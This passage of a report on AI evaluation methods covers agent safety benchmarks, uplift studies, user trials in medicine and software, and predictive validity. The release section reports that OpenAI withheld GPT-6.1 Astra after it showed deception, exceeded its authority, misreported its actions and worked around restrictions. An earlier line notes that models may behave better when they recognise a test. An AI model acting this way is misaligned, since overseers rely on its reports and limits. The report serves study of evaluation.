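Rabanser and colleagues applied the measure to the airline tasks in τ-bench. Their AI judge checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, got amounts right, verified customers' identities and resisted attempts to get around the policy. It examined the whole conversation, so it could catch an agent that skipped the identity check but happened to serve the right person.

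The newest leading models had markedly fewer violations than earlier ones. Most violations were of low or medium severity, and serious ones were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind for every model, which matters for a shop that wants an agent to pay refunds. The results cover only 26 tasks and depend on a judge that can make mistakes. If the judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of harmless tasks, an agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% would appear to have a rate of about 1.1%. Faulty tasks also matter, since nearly all agents got better safety scores on the 26 tasks without known errors than on the full set of 50.

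The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for a decline in safety. An agent that behaves safely in 99% of tasks and causes catastrophic harm in the rest would have a safety score of 0.99. If its consistency, robustness and predictability averaged 0.80, including safety as a fourth equal part would raise its overall score to about 0.85. A hard constraint is the right choice, but their safety score is itself an average, so a constraint on it would still allow some rare disasters. Separate limits for each level of severity would solve this problem.

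### How many clean runs are enough

A serious violation may be so rare that it never occurs during a test. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a limit of about 1% for the shop's 300 clean cases. One serious error among them would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

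The rule assumes that the runs are independent, which repeated runs of the same task may not be. On τ-bench, five runs of each of the 26 tasks make 130 runs. If none of them had contained a serious violation, the rule would give a limit of 2.3%. But if an agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the extra runs add no information, and the limit for 26 tasks is about 11%. New tasks are therefore usually more useful than extra repetitions for finding rare harm.

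The limit also applies only to the kind of task in the sample. Testing an agent on three hundred polite refund requests does not show how it handles fraudsters. Deliberately difficult cases will reveal failures sooner, but the failure rate on them is not the rate in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in deployment.

Testing alone can't show that a system meets the safety levels some industries require. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure.

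A shop can rely less on the agent's good behaviour by limiting what the agent can do. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the AI model only propose actions, while separate software authorises them. A payment system could reject every refund above £100 whatever the agent tried, and engineers can check that rule far more easily than they can predict what a language model will do. The agent could still send £90 to the wrong person, so the shop would have to test for errors that the payment system allows.

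### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

Few safety benchmarks measure how severe a harm would be or estimate how common it would be in use. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and made ten recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the review found |
|---|---|
| State which risks the benchmark leaves out | 34% did |
| Search for failures that nobody has defined in advance | 81% tested only known risks |
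| Include known weaknesses of machine learning, such as trouble with unfamiliar data | Only five benchmarks covered risks of this kind |
| Adjust failure rates for how common each situation is in use | 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates |
| Base severity levels on an established scale | 36 benchmarks distinguished levels, and 14 of these justified them |
| Calculate uncertainty | 94% acknowledged it, usually in a disclaimer |
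| Define the harm and state whose values the definition reflects | 38% used an established framework, regulation or social standard |
| Record the exact versions of the model, instructions and grader | No overall figure |
| Base tests on real use | 68% used isolated, single exchanges |
| Revise the benchmark with the people affected | No overall figure |

Yu and colleagues assigned benchmarks to these categories by hand and describe the counts as indicative rather than exact. The review documents missing features but doesn't show that any benchmark gives wrong answers. A simple pass-or-fail test can still reveal that a new model is easier to trick than its predecessor.

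The missing features matter more when someone uses a score to judge whether a product is safe enough. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower limit on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, much as engineers design bridges to carry more than the expected load. This is sensible for tests made of ordinary requests, but not for OpenAI's deliberately difficult computer tasks, where the failure rate is probably much higher than in normal work.

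They also show how a low failure rate can still be costly. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of a benchmark's tests involving copyright. The researchers combined this with rough estimates of how many users try to get around safeguards (1% of requests), how often infringement leads to a legal claim (0.2%), a platform's yearly requests (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591):

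$$0.006 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 \times 3{,}600{,}000 \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$14{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

Most of these inputs are guesses based on proxies, so the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation is still useful because it makes each assumption visible, and a company can replace the weakest ones with data from its own records.

### When safety scores follow capability

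*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses which found that safety benchmark scores often track general capability instead of methods that specifically reduce risk, so more capable models often score better even if their developers have done nothing specific to make them safer. Critics call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents such a gain as progress on safety. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) cites work that has since found a similar link between capability and safety scores in agents.

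A safety gain can be real even when it correlates with capability. An agent that calculates refunds more accurately will overcharge fewer customers, whatever the reason for its improvement. But the score can't show whether a particular safety method worked. Comparing the same model with and without the method would show that. The score may also rise while the model becomes more useful to criminals, so a separate test of dangerous abilities would help.

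Jiang found the opposite distortion in VLA-Arena, where success made a model look more dangerous. This benchmark ranks models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. It adds a penalty for each unsafe event, such as knocking over an object, and readers take a lower total to mean a safer model.

The older version of its software checked for fallen objects by comparing each object's position with a stored starting position that was often wrong, in some cases about 7 cm too high. To isolate the error, Jiang tested a robot that never moved. The software still recorded teapots as fallen in 86.7% of trials, and the objects in another set of tasks as fallen in all 1,950 trials. Because the software ran this check only after a robot completed its task, models that succeeded more often received more false penalties.

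Jiang then scored identical recordings of two models, π₀ and SmolVLA, with both versions of the software.

| Model | Average cost, older version | Average cost, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 3.9 | 15.3 |

The order reversed although neither robot had behaved differently. When Jiang removed the penalty for fallen objects from the older software, the difference between the models almost disappeared. Published results for 26 of the 30 models on the leaderboard are consistent with that version, so the error may have affected most of the ranking.

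The newer version reported no fallen objects in 5,720 trials with the motionless robot. It still stores the wrong positions, but they no longer affect the result because it checks only whether an object has tipped over. For all the trials together, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.05% on the rate of such reports. Jiang instead calculates separate limits of 0.3% to 2.9% for the eight groups of tasks, which are more informative because an error could affect only one group. Jiang does not accept either version's order as a safety ranking.

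The motionless robot serves the same purpose as the do-nothing agent that exposed faults in τ-bench. An agent that takes no action should fail most tasks but cause no damage. Running one through a safety benchmark takes little effort and would have revealed this error before any model was ranked. Evaluators should also report violations separately for successful and failed attempts, since an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to do harm.

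### Harmful uplift

A harmful answer that repeats what a search engine would find is less dangerous than one that gives a novice the one step they could not work out. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful, usually stops once the harmful answer appears. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring what people can do with the answer. They define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm compared with existing tools.

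Their design has three conditions. People work with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI model works alone, and people work with the model. The main measure compares the performance of people with the model (*HAI*) and without it (*H*):

$$U = \frac{HAI}{H}$$

If people complete 10% of the steps in a task with ordinary tools and 30% with the model, the uplift is 3. Testing the model alone helps explain the result. If it also completes 30%, the people may have done little more than pass on its answers.

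Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks along several dimensions and checking that results on the proxy predict results on other, similar tasks. Their example of strong prediction is explaining more than 25% of the variation in performance, which could still leave up to three-quarters unexplained. It is also uncertain whether a proxy that predicts results on other harmless tasks would predict results on the dangerous one.

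They would also change the usual statistical priorities, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. A study should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift of concern, for which they suggest a value such as 5. If it finds no significant effect, the researchers should test whether the uplift falls within acceptable limits set in advance. A study can fail to find a difference because it has too few participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues consider many existing studies by AI companies too small.

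The ratio is the same for a rise from 1% to 5% as for a rise from 15% to 75%, though the second enables many more people to succeed. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small study, though, the lack of unaided successes may be chance. If none of 20 unaided people succeed, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%. A report should therefore give both success rates, with margins of error, alongside the ratio.

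Uplift also matters less for models that need little human help. OpenAI reports that expert testers found GPT-6 Astra, without its usual safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-protected browsers. For a model like that, it may be more important to compare the model alone with a skilled attacker. Evaluators also need to test the released product with its safeguards on, since most malicious users would have to get past them. At launch, the public version of Astra refused to write demonstration attacks.

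Vaccaro and colleagues report no new measurements, so their proposal remains untested. It is still a better basis for claims about misuse than a refusal rate, because it counts only the help that people could not easily get elsewhere. However, human trials take months and models change faster than that, so the researchers suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and saving trials for spot checks and worrying cases. Such predictions would be least dependable for models with abilities that earlier ones lacked, where mistakes would matter most.

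### Safety as a condition of release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of how it reported what it had done.

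Both evaluations concern legitimate work, so a model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still fail them. They also measure something that a leaderboard of completed tasks would miss or even reward. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Persistence helps an agent finish a long job but can also lead it to work around a restriction, so safety and capability don't always rise together.

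OpenAI treated the risk of misuse differently. When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company strengthened its safeguards and released the model, plausibly because refusals and monitoring can keep attackers from using a dangerous ability. These safeguards help less against an agent that misreports its own actions, because its supervisors partly depend on those reports.

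The decision is good evidence that a safety evaluation can stop a commercially important launch. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI set the bar in the right place, because the company also wrote the tests and made the decision. To judge the bar, outsiders would need the scores, the number of runs and a pass mark fixed in advance. Comparing a new model with the previous one is also not enough, since the previous one may itself be unsafe. Small declines are easy to miss too, because a model that exceeds its authority in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without doing so.

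A release test also comes too late to prevent harm inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wants safety during internal development as well as when a model reaches users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out separate measures for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in all internal use that involves tools, and has at times paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

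## Studying AI with real users and after release

A model can pass its release tests and still fail once people use it. Tests without users miss how people word their requests, what they leave out, whether they trust an answer and what they do with it. They can also miss what the product adds to the model, such as web search or hidden instructions. A customer might tell the refund agent that "the blue one" arrived broken without giving an order number, or misread a correct reply and post the item to the wrong address. A test that gives the agent complete requests and checks the shop's records would miss both problems.

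### A medical chatbot with and without its users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, measured how much difference users make. The trial asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

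The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
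|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also often failed to pick out the correct suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in people's final answers. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency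 care.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was smaller for choosing an action, where the scoring doesn't have this problem.

Tests without real users would not have predicted these failures. The models did well on 236 related questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on each scenario did not predict which conditions real people would miss.

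The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current chatbots would perform. The trial is stronger evidence that a model's score when tested alone can't substitute for the score of a person using it.

### How the interface changes the answers

Evaluators usually test a model through its API, the connection that lets other software send it requests. But most people use a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions, moderation and search. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences matter for ChatGPT. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several kinds of safety. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant each question three times under each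 of four conditions, collecting 4,812 responses within a week.

| Accuracy | API, no search | Website, no search | API with search | Website with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every case. On SafetyBench, it also reversed the order, so the website did better than the API. On BBQ, the differences between the website and the API were small enough to be due to chance.

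The website and the API differed more in other ways than in accuracy. With search on, the website gave inconsistent answers to 21% of the BBQ questions over three attempts. Only 4% of the pages cited for a question appeared in both the website's and the API's answers. Testing through the API would therefore be a poor way to check which sources ChatGPT's users see.

Encarnación and colleagues also found that the model sometimes refused a question on one attempt and answered it on another. They argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. The concern is reasonable, but the audit recorded only six refusals, all on questions about bias, so it is weak evidence about how the model handles requests for dangerous help. The audit also covered only one product and used exam-style questions. Even so, a shop can easily avoid the problem by testing its refund agent through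 the same chat window that customers will use.

### What each stage of evidence can establish

Evaluators can study use in stages and expose more people to a system as the evidence for it improves.

| Stage | What evaluators do | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User study | Give people realistic but invented tasks | Where requests and understanding break down | How people behave when the stakes are real |
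| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who gets the AI | Whether access to the AI changes an outcome | Rare harms, other settings and later versions |
| Limited release | Give the product to some users and watch closely | Technical faults and whether people adopt it | Slow effects and unusual uses |
| Continuous monitoring | Track outcomes, complaints and incidents | New failures and changes after an update | Whether the AI caused a change |

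Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. If a shop gave an AI assistant to the employees who asked for it, and they then settled refunds faster, the reason might be that they were already the most motivated staff. If the shop instead chose employees at random, those with and without the assistant would be alike on average, so a large difference in results would probably come from the assistant.

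The stages can overlap or change order. The Oxford trial was both a user study and a randomised trial. A company may need a limited release to get a product working before a trial is worthwhile.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, took one tool, AI Consult, through most of these stages. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but may ignore its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's development.

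In the first version, released in February 2024, clinicians had to ask for advice. Penda reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda then made the tool run automatically and gave it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in January 2025. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, recording its advice without showing it to anyone.

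The comparison showed that during the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left the problems unresolved almost as often as those who didn't see them. Checking only the tool's advice would have missed this. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and after that they resolved more alerts. Staff also learned from watching clinicians at work that the tool had become too slow when handling many requests at once, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

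Korom and colleagues then compared almost 40,000 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666. By their ratings, the group with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so an AI grader would have made the tool look better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

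OpenAI funded this study, recruited the doctors and helped with the analysis. The doctors saw only written notes, so some of the improvement may have come from better record-keeping.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a separate randomised trial that tested whether patients did better. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It randomised the 103 clinicians instead of the patients, because a clinician who learned something from the tool would also apply it to patients seen without it.

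This choice makes a trial less precise, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A standard formula gives the number of independent patients that would provide the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of patients, *m* is the number per clinician and ρ is the correlation between patients of the same clinician. The main analysis had 9,347 patients, or about 91 per clinician. If ρ were only 0.01, these patients would provide as much information as about 4,900 independent patients.

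Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group. The interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that the tool reduced failures.

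The tool may still have been useful. The estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five would be worthwhile for a chain with more than 1,000 visits a day, especially as the model cost about $0.04 per patient. A trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

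Agweyu and colleagues found clearer gains in the clinicians' work. The odds that experts would approve a diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times higher with the tool. The experts also judged about 4% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, which may help explain why better advice made so little measurable difference to patients.

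Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent the child home without the AI tool. The case illustrates how an alert can help, but finding out how often alerts improve health requires comparing groups with and without the tool.

### Developers who thought AI made them faster

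Users' own impressions are a poor substitute for such a comparison. In METR's first trial with software developers, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 people who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the change in completion time:

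$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

Defining the tasks in advance was important. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and these counts can rise just because AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the cut had been 20%. AI actually increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of almost 40%. The finding applies to developers who knew large, demanding projects very well, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to other work or later models. Because the developers misjudged how AI affected their own work, evaluators should also be cautious about surveys like Penda's, in which every clinician with AI Consult who responded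 said it had improved their care.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update its earlier result with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed completion time by −18% for the ten returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

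Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time by 75% on three of them and makes no difference on the rest. The average saving across all ten is 22.5%, but if the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but its data are very weak evidence of how much. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

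Every alternative METR lists has a drawback. Giving all developers the same tasks stops them from withholding any, but makes the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI makes it harder to recruit people who depend on AI. Shorter, better-paid trials may persuade more people to comply. METR has also used 5,305 records of its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate an upper limit on time savings. Such records are plentiful, but evaluators have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

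### Proposals for shared field evaluations

Few organisations could run trials like these for every tool they buy. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes sharing the work through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Its "testing sandbox" would give large panels of people realistic tasks to do remotely with commercial AI products. Participants would record how they phrased requests, where they got confused and when they gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks, so evaluators could see what changes when real people take part.

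For example, a transport company might want to know which steps in planning routes and notifying customers still need a dispatcher. FRAME would have panel members work through these steps and compare their results with those from the scripted sessions. A "metrics hub" would then publish measures such as rework, abandonment, signs of harm and differences between groups of users.

The proposal addresses a real need, but it includes no trial results and doesn't specify formulas for its measures. People in a recreated workplace don't face the consequences of a real mistake. Schwartz and Waters hope eventually to automate some testing with "digital twins", simulated users based on the panels' recorded behaviour. These may be more realistic than the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, but FRAME would have to check them against new groups of people. Sponsors would pay for studies and suggest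 questions, while the university's policies would govern methods and publication.

FRAME grew out of a working group started by Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI with the public. Two of its leaders, Chowdhury and Kumar, make a similar case in an opinion piece, *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*. They argue that evaluators should borrow from user experience research, which uses different methods at different stages of a product. They recommend starting with open-ended user testing to find out what goes wrong, then using benchmarks once it is clear what to measure.

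That order makes sense, but the piece supports it mostly with anecdotes, such as one about a coding agent that did well on a benchmark and then struggled in hands-on trials. Chowdhury has also founded a company to build this kind of testing. The Oxford and Kenyan studies are better evidence for the argument.

### Turning use into new tests

Usage records can provide test cases that nobody thought to write before release. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer twice because she sent the same request by email and chat. The shop can add both messages to the past requests it replays, with a single payment as the correct result. The case belongs in the separate set of rare cases, and the shop can run it after every update.

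Penda logged more than 8,000 model calls a day and mainly tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. A high share could mean that clinicians hadn't seen the alert, hadn't read it or disagreed with it, so staff had to examine individual cases to decide what to fix. They also reviewed reports of harm to patients and found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

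Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and Schwartz and Waters warn that these reports are prone to survivorship bias. A customer who gives up on the refund agent may never complain, so the shop should also read a random sample of ordinary conversations and contact some customers who left early. It will still miss people, as Penda did when its routine follow-up calls reached only about 39% of the patients in its study.

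Privacy limits what evaluators can collect. Korom and colleagues used only the visits of patients who had agreed to research use of their data, about 78% of those eligible, and removed identifying details before doctors saw the notes. Removing names isn't always enough, since an unusual illness or order can identify someone. FRAME would avoid using an organisation's private records by recreating its work with invented cases and suitable participants, such as qualified nurses. But inventing details can remove whatever caused the original failure, so the shop should check that the old version of its agent still fails the recreated case.

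### Whether field studies are too slow

AI companies replace models within months, but the Oxford trial appeared in February 2026 with results for models from 2024. Much of that delay came after the researchers had collected their data, which took eight weeks. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their patients in twelve weeks, but their paper also took many more months to appear. METR, by contrast, published its first developer trial in July 2025, weeks after the period it covered. A company that prepared a trial in advance could have early results while its model was still in use, although a 14-day follow-up like Penda's would miss effects that take longer to appear.

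The objection is strongest against treating an old number as current. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. Findings about how people behave may last longer. For example, patients will probably continue to leave out symptoms, and evaluators can test whether a new model asks about them.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running randomised trials separately from product releases, ideally every six months, and using them to check whether faster benchmarks are still valid. Its author, Luca Righetti, thinks a shortage of skilled people, especially to manage operations, is a bigger obstacle than cost. Companies could sensibly run quick tests on every new version and use the trials to find out how far to trust those tests.

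Waiting for a trial before every decision would also be risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. A limited release with close monitoring is a reasonable compromise when mistakes are small and reversible, as with a £20 refund.

### Severe hazards

Researchers can sometimes use a harmless proxy task to address the other objection, that studies with people would be unethical for severe hazards. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that used a common laboratory procedure as the proxy. In a larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, AI did not substantially increase the share of novices who completed complex laboratory procedures. Righetti reports in a post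 for METR that the result surprised most specialists and expert forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

The ethical objection therefore rules out some experiments but not all research with people. It is stronger against learning from a limited release, because some harms can't be reversed. A shop can correct a mistaken refund and add the case to its tests, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous pathogen. For hazards like that, evaluators need evidence from safe substitutes before the AI system is released, and later monitoring can supplement that evidence but not replace it.

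## Checking whether test scores predict performance in use

Trials with real users take months, so most decisions about a new model will still depend on test scores. Evaluators can measure how well those scores predict performance in use, which is called their predictive validity. Evaluators can't determine this just by looking at the tasks, because a test with artificial tasks may predict performance better than one with realistic tasks.

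### How to test a forecast

Suppose the online shop has used five refund agents over the past two years. It has each agent's score on the replayed refund requests and the share of that agent's real refunds that staff later had to correct. The shop ranks the agents on both measures.

| Agent | Rank on the test | Rank in use | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
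| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how closely the two orders agree:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* is the number of agents. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The shop's result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which looks strong, although the agent that won the test came second in use. Five agents in random order would agree at least this closely about 7% of the time, so the shop needs more agents before it can trust the result.

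The shop should choose which outcome to compare with test scores before it looks at the data. If it checks refund errors, complaints, speed and cost, one of them may correlate with the scores by chance. The shop also deployed only agents with good test scores, so it has no data on how the weak ones would have done with customers. This gap usually makes a test look less predictive than it is.

As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, a stable order doesn't show that the scores are accurate. All five agents could make three times as many errors in use as on the test and still keep the same order. To decide whether any of them can work unsupervised, the shop also needs to know how much worse they perform in use than on the test.

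### Judging leaderboards by whether their rankings transfer

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose judging agent leaderboards by predictive validity. They work with AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents help maintain industrial equipment, and suggest three ways to check whether a ranking holds on new tasks.

| Check | New tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
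| Held-out scenarios | A random part of the same benchmark | Rank agents on some chiller faults and test them on others |
| Transfer between subsets | A type of equipment left out of the ranking | Rank agents on chillers and test them on hydraulic pumps |
| Altered wording | The same tasks with new phrasing, names or dates, or with irrelevant details added | "Chiller 6" becomes "Unit-CHX-06" |

The held-out check is the easiest to pass, so failing it is strong evidence against a ranking. A ranking that passes may still be wrong for a different type of equipment.

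Patel and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of six agent benchmarks, which found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between them. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.32 would agree on which of two agents is better roughly 61% of the time, and two with a correlation of 0.85 would agree roughly 83% of the time. A buyer who relied on an unrelated benchmark could therefore choose only slightly better than chance. But these figures only compare benchmarks with each other. Two benchmarks may disagree because they test different abilities, and each could still predict performance at its own kind of work.

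A competition with 149 teams gives more direct evidence, because the organisers ranked agents on public tasks and again on hidden ones. For planning, the correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 across 20 teams, and average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. Patel and colleagues treat this second correlation as suggestive only.

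They also commit to giving up their position under certain conditions, one of which is a correlation of 0.85 or more between old and new tasks on at least two of the three checks. This threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the scores are, because random error lowers a measured correlation even if the true order never changes. In the planning contest, the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many teams were tied. Running the same test twice and correlating the results would show the highest correlation the noise allows.

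To rank individual agents, Patel and colleagues suggest a composite score:

$$PV = \alpha\,\bar{Y} - \beta\,\sigma_{\text{rank}} - \gamma\,\text{IQR}$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the agent's average score on the benchmark, σ is how much its rank varies across the three checks, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its scores on individual tasks. The combined score is an average with penalties for instability. The researchers have not yet fixed the weights α, β and γ or tested whether the combined score predicts anything. It also isn't predictive validity in the usual sense, which is a property of a test across a whole group of agents. The IQR penalty behaves oddly with pass-or-fail grades, because an agent that passes 70% of tasks has an IQR of 1, but agents that pass 80% and 20% both have an IQR of 0.

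The proposal is more convincing as an argument against relying on a single average. In one study that Patel and colleagues discuss, an agent that consulted its reference material in several steps reached about 90% accuracy on ten maintenance scenarios, while one that searched once reached 50% to 68%. The more accurate agent took about two minutes, and the other 9 to 20 seconds. A plant that needs an answer within 30 seconds would do better with the faster agent, despite its lower score.

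All three checks still use test tasks, without customers or working machinery, so they can't confirm that a ranking will hold in use. They can only show that a ranking is unlikely to hold.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A 70% benchmark score has no meaning outside that benchmark, so it is hard to compare with outcomes in use. METR's time horizon, the most prominent attempt to connect test results with real work, instead uses hours of skilled human work as its unit.

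METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. In January 2026, it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

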